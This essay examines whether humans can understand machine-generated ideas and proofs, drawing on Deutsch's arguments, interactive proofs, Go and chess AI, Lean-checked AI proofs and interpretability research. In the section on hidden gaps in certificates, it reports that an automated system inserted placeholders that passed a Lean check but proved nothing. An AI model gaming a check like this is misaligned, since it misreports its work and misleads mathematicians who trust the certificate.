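3. People can add both. They already do it with pencil and paper, and if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
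4. A special organ for some kind of thought wouldn't change this. It could affect the rest of the brain only through electrical and chemical signals, and an artificial device could send the same signals.
5. As for software, people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and this method can reach any explanation.
6. If something remained beyond us even with unlimited speed and memory, it would have no explanation at all. To believe in such things, Deutsch says, amounts to believing in the supernatural.
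7. So nothing that can be explained is beyond human understanding.

The first four steps depend on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which most people in this debate accept. Deutsch draws the same conclusion about machines in a conversation hosted by Joseph Walker, *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. He says that no AI can exceed the range of a universal computer, so an AI could be at most a person.

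Mathematics doesn't provide an easy counterexample. Deutsch accepts that almost all mathematical propositions are undecidable. But if a law of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists would write the function as $f(x)$ and study its properties. They could still understand the law, even though they couldn't make some predictions from it.

Steps 5 and 6 are much weaker. Step 6 goes from "humans can't explain it" to "it has no explanation". Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch would reply that chimpanzees don't explain anything, while people have crossed the threshold and can explain everything. But that reply assumes step 5, so step 6 can't be used to support step 5. McGinn says that consciousness has a natural explanation that our kind of mind can't reach, and this view is consistent with science.

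When Patel asked what could falsify the theory, Deutsch answered that no experiment could, because it is a philosophical theory. His defense is that anyone who claims something is impossible should explain *why*, as mathematicians do when they prove that a proposition is undecidable. This is a reasonable demand, and McGinn tries to meet it with his argument about bats. But if every such attempt failed, we would know only that nobody has found a barrier, not that none exists. Tegmark's argument about better brains has the same gap.

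### Are all people universal explainers?

Patel's main objection to the idea that everyone is a universal explainer is that people differ so much. He says 21 to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, which means they couldn't reliably add up a bank deposit slip. If the idea is right, he argues, these people should be able to explain quantum computing.

Deutsch answered that they could, except for those with serious brain defects. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Nothing in the friend's brain prevents him, and when some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Someone who thinks mostly in terms of pride and fear rather than logic would have to learn more than a language, but he could do that too.

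Patel found it suspicious that the same people would happen to choose both low test scores and badly paid jobs. He also said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, as highly as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unknown trait that makes parents treat them alike without realising it. This explanation requires unrelated families to respond in the same way to a trait that no researcher has identified.

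In Walker's discussion, Steven Pinker said that such findings can't be "blown off", though he agreed that genes may act indirectly. For instance, a child who finds reading easy may spend more time in libraries. Deutsch had already argued that the usual debate over genes and environment leaves out creativity, the main cause of what people do.

Deutsch's account of the twins is strained, but his argument doesn't need it. Step 2 allows people to differ in speed and memory, and genes could affect both. Suppose one student understands a chapter on quantum computing in a week, and another needs ten years and a roomful of notes. They can understand the same things in principle, even though the second will never finish the book. To refute Deutsch, Patel would need someone who couldn't understand the chapter even with unlimited time, paper and patient teaching, and no literacy survey tests for that.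 But nobody has unlimited time, so Deutsch's conclusion is less useful if it depends on having it.

Patel also asked about animals. A cat that has never seen another cat open a door may climb onto a counter and jump on the handle. It seems to have guessed and tested the guess, which looks like a limited form of creativity. If cats can have limited creativity, people might too. In an essay from the same month, *Contra David Deutsch on AI*, Patel wrote that Deutsch's theory can't explain "why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid".

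Deutsch replied that a wolf chasing a rabbit uses a sophisticated inherited program to dodge trees it has never seen before, and that a cat's program for jumping on branches could also work on door handles. A dog caught in a bush can only shake itself, he said, because it has no concept of making things briefly worse to get free. This may be right about cats and dogs, but inherited programs could be used to explain almost any clever behaviour by an animal. The sharp line between people and animals is therefore more an assumption of the theory than evidence for it.

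### A trillion steps by hand

Step 3 also needs a closer look, because running a program isn't the same as understanding it. Suppose a machine reaches an answer in a trillion ($10^{12}$) arithmetic operations. That isn't many by current standards. A language model with 500 billion adjustable numbers, all of them in use, needs about that many to produce a single word or piece of a word. A year has about $3.15 \times 10^7$ seconds, so a person who does one operation a second with a pencil, and never sleeps, needs

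$$\frac{10^{12}}{3.15 \times 10^{7}} \approx 32{,}000 \text{ years.}$$

A relay of 400 people, each working for 80 years, could finish the job. They could all follow the rules perfectly without knowing whether the numbers were about the weather, a chess position or a joke.

The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. A common reply is that the man, the book and his notes together understand Chinese. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the man understands Chinese, and the question here is what a person can understand.

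Deutsch distinguishes explaining from computing. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he sees science as noticing a problem, guessing at explanations, and criticising and testing them. He also wants to speed up the thinking itself rather than hand people a pile of paper. Someone who could do a million operations a second would finish the trillion operations in under 12 days, and with a much larger memory she might understand them as a whole.

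That person would be very different from anyone alive. Deutsch told Patel that even an ape could have a human intellect if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons, but nobody concludes that apes can understand quantum theory. Deutsch could fairly answer that the ape would need a new program, while a person needs only more of what she already has. Even so, his argument shows what people could become, and is much weaker evidence of what they can understand with the brains they have.

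Understanding a computation sometimes takes far less work than carrying it out. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time takes 999,999 additions. But if we pair the first with the last, the second with the second-last and so on, we get 500,000 pairs that each add up to 1,000,001, so the total is 500,000,500,000. The machine's trillion operations may have a short explanation like this. Chess grandmasters have already learned a few concepts that researchers extracted from a program.

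But some explanations may have no short version. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over 60 years would read about 2.6 billion words. If the shortest explanation of something took ten billion words, nobody could read it all, even if every sentence was easy. A forum post, *Are human brains universal*, points out that people can store a problem electronically when it is too big for working memory, but that being able to describe a problem doesn't mean being able to solve it. The obstacle to understanding an explanation that is too long is time, so it isn't closed to us in McGinn's sense, though the difference may not matter much to anyone who has to deal with a machine that uses such explanations.

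### Correct theories that nobody finds intuitive

Vlerick and Boudry object to McGinn's argument for a different reason. They say he confuses having an accurate theory whose parts fit together with feeling that the theory makes sense, both of which people call "understanding". People can have the feeling without the accuracy, as when astronomers for centuries found it easy to make sense of a system in which the sun goes round the earth.

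People can also have an accurate theory without feeling that they understand it. Quantum theory allows a particle to be in a combination of two places at once, and physicists calculate with this very successfully even though it seems impossible to picture. So people might discover the true theory of how the brain and consciousness are linked even if they find the link baffling. Ideas can become less baffling over time. The claim that invisible organisms kill people once seemed as absurd as anything in quantum theory does now.

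A related argument is that science isn't bound by the limits of one unaided mind. *On Fodor's Problem*, a philosophy paper about how human thought works, says there is no reason to think an individual without help can do what science can. Scientists have instruments, mathematical notation, colleagues who find their mistakes, and centuries of written results. Thousands of people together developed modern physics, which no one person could have invented. Vlerick argued similarly in 2014 that biological constraints on the mind do not entail cognitive closure, the permanent inability to understand some ideas.

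These arguments show that closure doesn't follow from our being baffled by a problem, or from the weakness of a single brain. Vlerick and Boudry concede in a footnote that this doesn't prove human minds are open to everything. People did manage to invent the concepts of quantum theory, so that example doesn't show whether there are other concepts nobody could invent. The arguments are also a little unfair to McGinn, who doesn't rely only on bafflement. His argument about bats concerns which concepts people can form.

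Culture has the same problem as the relay of calculators. A large enough community could have a correct theory that nobody understood as a whole, because each member understood only one part. Something like this is already true of big engineering projects, although somebody can explain how each part connects to its neighbours.

### Knowing who will win

Even if we couldn't understand some of a machine's ideas, we might still know a lot about what it would do. A chess fan who watches Magnus Carlsen play Stockfish can be nearly certain that Carlsen won't win, but he can't say which moves Stockfish will play. If he guesses each move correctly half the time, the chance that he predicts all 40 of Stockfish's moves in a game is $1/2^{40}$, or about one in a trillion. If he could reliably predict Stockfish's move in every position, he could play those moves himself and be as good as Stockfish. So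 people can't fully predict the moves of a player better than they are, but they can often predict the result.

The prediction works because the fan knows Stockfish's goal and how good it is at achieving it. If someone had secretly set the program to lose, the fan would be wrong about nearly every game. If people didn't know a machine's goals, they could predict from its ability only that it would probably achieve them.

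### Checking a claim without understanding it

People can also check some claims that they couldn't have worked out. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The friend can always answer correctly if the colours are different, but can only guess if the balls are identical, and would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the woman has excellent evidence of a difference that she can't see.

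Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker who has little time but can ask questions and toss coins. In December 1989 Carsten Lund and three colleagues found a way to check enormous sums like this. A small example shows the method. Take the formula

$$f(x, y) = x + y + 2xy$$

and add up its values when $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1. There are four values, 0, 1, 1 and 4, so the total is 6. The checker can verify the total without adding up the values:

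1. The prover claims that the total is 6. As support, he gives her the sum over both values of $y$ with $x$ left open, which is $4x + 1$.
2. The checker tries $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and gets $1 + 5 = 6$, as claimed. She then picks a random number for $x$, say 7, which gives 29.
3. The prover has to justify the 29. He gives her the formula for $x = 7$ with $y$ left open, which is $15y + 7$.
4. She tries $y = 0$ and $y = 1$ and gets $7 + 22 = 29$. She picks a random $y$, say 3, which gives 52, and works out $f(7, 3)$ herself. It is also 52, so she accepts.

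If the prover had claimed that the total was 8, he would have needed a false formula in step 1, such as $6x + 1$. At $x = 7$ that gives 43 instead of 29, so he would have had to defend another false number, and the checker's own calculation at the end would almost certainly have exposed him. He escapes only if the false formula and the true one agree at one of her random numbers. They agree at few points, so this is very unlikely if she chooses from billions of numbers.

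The method saves no work with two variables, but with 100 variables the sum has $2^{100}$ terms, about $10^{30}$, and the checker needs only 100 rounds.

Within weeks of Lund's result, Adi Shamir extended the method and proved that IP = PSPACE, which means that two sets of yes-or-no questions are the same. IP is the set of questions for which a prover can convince such a checker when the answer is yes and has almost no chance of fooling her when it is no. PSPACE is the set of questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. These include whether the first player can force a win in a very large board game with a limited number of moves. Answering that directly could take longer than the age of the universe, but a checker with an ordinary computer could verify a powerful machine's answer without trusting the machine.

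The checker gets very strong evidence that the answer is right, but not an explanation. The colour-blind woman still doesn't know what red looks like, and someone who has verified that the first player can win may have no idea why. The checker also has to understand the question well enough to state it exactly. A board game has exact rules, so she can turn a question about it into a formula. She can't do that for a machine's claim that a new law would make people happier, or for a claim that uses a concept she doesn't have.

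## How far humans understand the results and internals of machines today

Machines now often give Go players, chess players and mathematicians moves and theorems that turn out to be right even when nobody can explain why, which puts these people in the position of the checker in an interactive proof. People worked out the reasons within hours in some cases, but still haven't after decades in others.

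### Move 37

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players had learned to avoid this early in a game because it lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the side. AlphaGo had first learned to predict human moves, and it estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play this one. Some commentators at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and commentators soon explained the move. The stone gave up territory at the side in return for influence over the centre, where it later worked together with AlphaGo's other stones. Professionals have since played similar moves themselves.

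The 1 in 10,000 figure measures how unusual the move was, not how hard it is to understand. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had considered about equally unlikely, and he won.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and three colleagues examined whether Go players in general had learned from such programs. They used a superhuman program to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, estimating how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. Move quality had barely changed for decades, then rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more previously unrecorded moves, and these were better than new moves had been before.

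Because a program judged the moves, players could have raised their scores by memorising what programs play. Shin and colleagues attribute about 40% of the improvement to this. The rest came from moves that differed from the program's choice, so players seem to have also learned some general principles. The study can't show which principles, or whether the players could state them.

### Wins that nobody can put into rules

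Humans have had less success understanding what computers have found in chess endgames. An endgame table lists the result of best play for every position with a small number of pieces. A computer builds it by working backwards from every checkmate, one move at a time. Researchers at Moscow State University finished the tables for seven pieces, counting the kings, in 2012. In the longest win they found, the stronger side needs 549 moves to give checkmate against the best defence.

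Chess experts have learned from the smaller endgame tables. For more than a century, books had said that a knight could hold out against two bishops from a certain defensive position. In 1983 a table by the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that the bishops nearly always win, though it can take them 66 moves. The grandmaster John Nunn later wrote books of practical advice based on five-piece tables. But nobody has found rules for the very long wins. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through one that lasts 262 moves and said that a grandmaster would be no better at such endings than a beginner.

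Anyone can follow these wins in the weakest sense, by checking that each move is legal and that the last one is mate, but people don't know a reason for the moves in between. The table is a list, which took up about 140 terabytes in the Moscow version, and it contains no concepts. So the wins don't show that the computer has a concept people can't form. Perhaps the positions have a pattern that nobody has noticed, or perhaps no description of the winning method is much shorter than the list.

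### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A neural network is a better place to look for new concepts. AlphaZero's network, which learned chess only by playing against itself, would fit on a cheap memory stick, so it can't store positions one by one and has to rely on regularities. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to find regularities that people didn't know and teach them to four leading grandmasters.

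When the network processes a position, its internal activity is a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists, which amounts to a weighted sum of the numbers. To find such a direction, they used positions in which AlphaZero had evaluated a good line of play and a clearly worse one. They looked for a sum that was higher along the good line than the bad one and used as few of the numbers as possible.

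Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers. In one position, the good line gives (3, 1) and the bad line gives (1, 1). In another, the good line gives (4, 2) and the bad line gives (2, 2). In both positions, the first number is higher for the good line and the second is the same for both lines, so the concept would be whatever the first number measures.

This method produces many candidates, and most of them are useless for teaching. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

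- Novelty. They compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games with its activity on games between strong human players, and kept directions that the first set accounted for better than the second.
- Teachability. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves in positions where the concept was strong. They trained it on some of these positions and kept the concept only if the student then agreed with its teacher more often in new ones.

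The filters removed the great majority of the candidates. The grandmasters then solved a set of puzzles that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved a new set based on the same concepts. They got no explanation in words because nobody had one.

All four grandmasters did better on the second set, by about 6 to 42 percentage points. That is encouraging, but each set contained only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain was one extra puzzle. There was no comparison group that solved both sets without seeing the solutions, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to strange positions. The right answer to each puzzle was defined as AlphaZero's move, so a grandmaster could have improved by learning which moves AlphaZero tends to choose, without becoming a stronger player.

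The teachability filter limits the conclusion more than the sample does. Schut and colleagues used it to discard whatever a weaker network couldn't learn from a few examples, which probably includes most of what people would find hardest. The study is good evidence that some of AlphaZero's knowledge was new to the best players and that they could learn it. It doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge is like that, because the researchers had discarded most candidates before any person saw them.

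### What a checked proof leaves out

Long before AI systems wrote proofs, mathematicians had some that were too long for anyone to read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. In 2016 three computer scientists proved that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, there are always three numbers of the same colour that satisfy $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. Their proof took up 200 terabytes.

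In such proofs, people designed the strategy and the machine did the tedious part. The mathematician Alexander Gamburd thinks this changed in 2026. In his polemical essay *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), he distinguishes a demonstration, which shows somebody why a statement is true, from a certificate, which only makes the statement certain. For three centuries mathematicians hardly needed the distinction, because they made a theorem certain by showing other mathematicians why it was true.

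Proof assistants such as Lean produce certificates that a proof is correct. An author writes a statement and its proof as code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already checked. A mathematician can therefore trust a checked argument even if it came from an unreliable source, such as an AI that tried thousands of wrong arguments first.

But Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Someone who wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes should state that for every number $n$ there is a prime greater than $n$. If she types "greater than 1" by mistake, Lean will accept a one-line proof, since 2 is a prime greater than 1. That proof is valid, but it doesn't show that there are infinitely many primes, and a person has to read the statement to notice the mistake.

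A certificate may also contain hidden gaps. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) reports that one team asked an automated system to translate the disproof into Lean, and the system filled the gaps with placeholders that passed the check but proved nothing. Another team completed the translation, but only by assuming two deep theorems that nobody had yet proved in Lean.

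The Erdős result also shows that humans can understand a machine's result well. On the same day, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that verified the argument and put it into ordinary mathematical language. They had to simplify and improve it first. The model had used tools from algebraic number theory. Nobody had expected these to matter for a question about points in a plane, but specialists already knew them.

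### The Navier-Stokes proof and the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 agents worked on it. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account that the agents needed 88 hours and that GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it.

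Two weeks later, mathematicians mostly believed the proof but had learned little from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. At 166 pages, the manuscript isn't unusually long for a major proof, so length can't be the main obstacle. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how its ideas connect. He thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

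A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge reported on 6 October that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean certified a different proof from the one mathematicians have been trying to read, and somebody would have to check the written one separately.

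There is some reason to think that people can understand the subject itself. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same problem, also with AI tools. Gamburd reports that Buckmaster explained their main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call.

OpenAI released its October batch of results on the day of Hansen's report. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that the 722 manuscripts cover 372 families of related results and came from a test in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report by The Verge, says that three papers disappeared within two days because of a sign error and that OpenAI revised more than a dozen others. OpenAI said it had formalised the main results of 300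 of the remaining 719 papers, or about 42%, in Lean.

For the others, readability matters more, because a person has to find any mistakes, which may be slow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes how a senior colleague of its writer's found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

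Hindustan Times reports that many of the leading mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October had similar complaints. They criticised the AI companies for almost impenetrable papers and for keeping new results secret. OpenAI had just said that its model had solved part of another famous problem, about the theory behind particle physics, in a 1,147-page proof. The company withheld the proof while five physicists considered what to do with it.

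### A proof its own author doesn't fully understand

On 20 November Alpöge posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how far the primes deviate from their average spacing. He chose the approach, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, supplied key steps. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he admitted he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

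Accounts differ on how far others have checked the proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, from 22 November, says specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified it. The newspaper's article three days later says nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the statement in the code is the real Riemann hypothesis. Both could be right if the specialists checked only that the code runs. Maynard was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

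Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, so mathematicians wanted a proof mainly for ideas they could use elsewhere, not for certainty. "We really wanted to know why it was true," Maynard said. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, comparing him to someone who finds the right book in a library of all possible books, and said that work on the hypothesis could now begin. Alpöge expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route.

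### Unread proofs and unreadable ones

All these proofs are at most a few months old, so people's difficulty understanding them now is weak evidence that they never will. Gamburd, who is as worried as anyone, says people can presumably still read the Navier-Stokes proof. He compares a result whose proof nobody has read yet to a promissory note, because any trained person could in principle ask to see the proof. He fears a proof too intricate for any human to follow in a lifetime. He expects such proofs before long, because training rewards a model for work that the proof checker accepts, not for clarity.

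That is a good reason to expect badly written proofs, but companies can change what they reward. They can also ask a model to rewrite and shorten its proof. A Lean certificate helps because it lets someone try a simpler version and find out at once whether it still works.

However, some proofs must be too long for a person to read. This follows from Turing's result that no program can always tell whether another program will stop. Suppose a computable formula gave a maximum length for the shortest proof of any provable statement, based on the statement's length. A program could then check every possible text up to that length to determine whether any given statement has a proof. This would let it tell whether other programs stop, which is impossible. So no such formula exists, and some fairly short provable statements have no proof that a person could read in a billion lifetimes. Adding an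 axiom can sometimes make such a proof enormously shorter. No one knows whether any theorem that mathematicians care about is of this kind.

Peter Sarnak of the Institute for Advanced Study has proposed a test of whether a machine can do mathematics without relying on human concepts. As Gamburd describes it, the tester gives a machine no human mathematics, states a famous conjecture and asks whether it is true. Sarnak expects machines to fail because the known proofs of such theorems rely on theories that people took generations to develop. A machine that succeeded would have had to create its own concepts or do without them. The system that solved Navier-Stokes had published human work on the problem to build on, so its proof should be easier to connect to ideas people already have.

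### Reading what happens inside a network

A person can follow a machine's proof without knowing how the machine found it. Researchers can now completely explain how some very small networks produce their results, and partially explain how large ones do.

Park describes a small network that researchers had trained to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. They found that it had turned addition into rotation. To add 5 hours to 9 o'clock this way, treat 9 as an angle of 270 degrees and 5 as one of 150. The total is 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, so the answer is 2 o'clock. The network stored each number as waves (sines and cosines) and combined them with rules from school trigonometry, such as

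$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

Nobody had taught the network this. Park argues that the researchers could decode it only because they recognised the mathematics. The same numbers would have looked like noise to someone who had never heard of sines and cosines.

For large language models, researchers usually begin with a concept they already have, such as refusing a request, and look for a pattern of activity in the model that accompanies it. They then alter the pattern to see whether the model uses it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reviews many such studies. In one, removing a single direction from a model's activity made the model refuse requests far less often, and adding it made the model refuse more.

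Testing by interference matters because a neat label can be misleading. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers read the inputs that activate a feature and give it a name. But Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and others in which features matched a nameable property of the input and had little effect on what the network computed next, so their names were accurate but explained almost nothing.

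The Jacobian Lens, a method that Wes Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, starts from the model's words instead. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, each showing how much one output of a system changes relative to a slight change in one input. Suppose raising one pattern of activity by 0.01 raises the model's score for the word "Paris" later in the text by 0.05, a slope of 5, and hardly changes the scores for other words. The lens would then associate the pattern with "Paris", even if the model hasn't mentioned the city yet.

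Pierucci and colleagues write that the patterns the lens can translate into words form what Gurnee and colleagues call J-space. J-space occupies only a specific part of the model's activity, and they liken it to a global workspace, a term from theories of the mind for the place where information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought. The lens finds what a model is in a position to say, and some of the activity outside J-space may be ordinary, so it would be wrong to treat all of it as alien. A person keeps her balance and parses grammar without being about to talk about either, and a scientist can still describe both.

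Another method, the Natural Language Autoencoder, measures how much information is lost when a model's activity is put into words. One half of the system writes a description of the activity, and the other half tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone. If the rebuilt version is close to the original, the description preserved most of the information. If it is poor, the description left something out, though the half that wrote it may be at fault. Even when the match is close, a human reader could misunderstand the description, because if researchers train the two halves together, the halves could come to use ordinary words with private meanings.

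None of these methods lists everything a large model contains, so nobody can say what fraction remains uninterpreted. Park thinks researchers have fragments but no general mathematical theory of how networks form concepts.

### Concepts without a human counterpart

Pierucci and colleagues suspect that part of what remains can't be put into human terms at all. They call a distinction that a model represents and uses, and for which people have no adequate concept, a xeno-representation. If $M$ is the set of all distinctions a model uses, and $H$ is the part of it that people can relate to their own concepts, the xeno-representations are what is left over:

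$$X = M \setminus H$$

Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature inside a model that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late branch in a computer program. "A surprise that changes what came before" is a fair attempt at describing the feature, but the model might be tracking something more exact that this phrase only approximates.

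Their formal argument is that a network's internal states can have more properties than humans can describe. A property is any way of dividing the states into those that have it and those that don't. In the idealised case of infinitely many states, there are uncountably many properties. Human descriptions are finite strings of symbols, all of which fit on a single numbered list. An uncountable set can't fit on such a list, as Georg Cantor proved, so some properties have no description.

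Real networks have finitely many states, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, so the argument has to change. A device with $N$ states has $2^N$ possible properties. A device with forty switches has $2^{40}$ states, about a trillion. Specifying an arbitrary property means saying whether each state has it, which takes about a trillion bits. In an alphabet of 30 symbols, that is more than 200 billion characters, about 14 times as much as someone could read in a lifetime of eight-hour days. Every property can be described, but for almost all of them even the shortest description is too long for a person to use.

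The same argument applies to a panel of 40 light switches, which has no concepts, and to human brains. Forty nerve cells that either fire or stay silent at a given moment have as many states as 40 switches, and a brain has billions of cells, so brains also have vastly more possible properties than anyone could describe. The count therefore can't show that machines have ideas that people lack.

The argument also counts the wrong properties. Pierucci and colleagues say that most of these properties are arbitrary and that only those the model reliably tracks and uses should count as representations. But everything a network computes follows from its program and its connection strengths, which fit in a file. A model with 500 billion connection strengths of two bytes each needs one terabyte. Any distinction the network uses therefore has a finite description, which consists of the file and the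 place to look in it. The properties that have no description in the infinite version of the argument are ones that no such network could use. A terabyte of numbers doesn't help anyone understand a concept. People would need a shorter explanation that they could learn, and counting properties doesn't show whether one exists.

Pierucci and colleagues accept that whether models contain xeno-representations is an empirical question, and they propose a way to look for them. Researchers would find a structure that recurs across many inputs, change it, and confirm that the change has specific, repeatable effects. They would compare these effects with those of random changes of the same size. If the structure is stable but every label researchers try is vague or inconsistent, it is a candidate xeno-representation.

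They don't report having found one, and their other evidence is indirect. Networks have learned useful maps of smells, for which many languages have few words, and models of birdsong find structure that nobody can translate. These cases show that a network can organise information before anyone has named its categories. But people can smell the difference between two odours they can't name, so they may lack only the word for a distinction they already make. They can also recognise thousands of faces that they couldn't describe.

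Pierucci and colleagues also ask why nearly everything researchers have found in language models looks familiar. They answer that researchers mostly search for familiar things, which is true of many of the methods. They also partly accept a simpler explanation, that these models learned from human writing, where human concepts are the most useful ones to have. If that is right, researchers are more likely to find a xeno-representation in a network that learned without human examples, as AlphaZero did, than in a chatbot.

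The proposed test also has a weakness, because whether investigators can label a structure depends on what they already know. If those who studied the small network that added by rotation hadn't known trigonometry, which is taught in school, they would have found a stable structure with clear effects and no sensible name. It would then have met the test for a xeno-representation.

A better test would try to teach the concept. Researchers could show people examples that the network had sorted, then ask them to sort new ones. Anyone who succeeded would have learned the distinction, even if they couldn't name it. It would mean little if a few volunteers failed after an hour, but if experts failed after years of training, with notes, computers and every teaching method anyone could think of, that would be decent evidence of cognitive closure. Even then, a better teacher might still succeed. Schut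 and colleagues ran a short version of this test with chess, and a longer one could start with the concepts they filtered out as too hard to teach.
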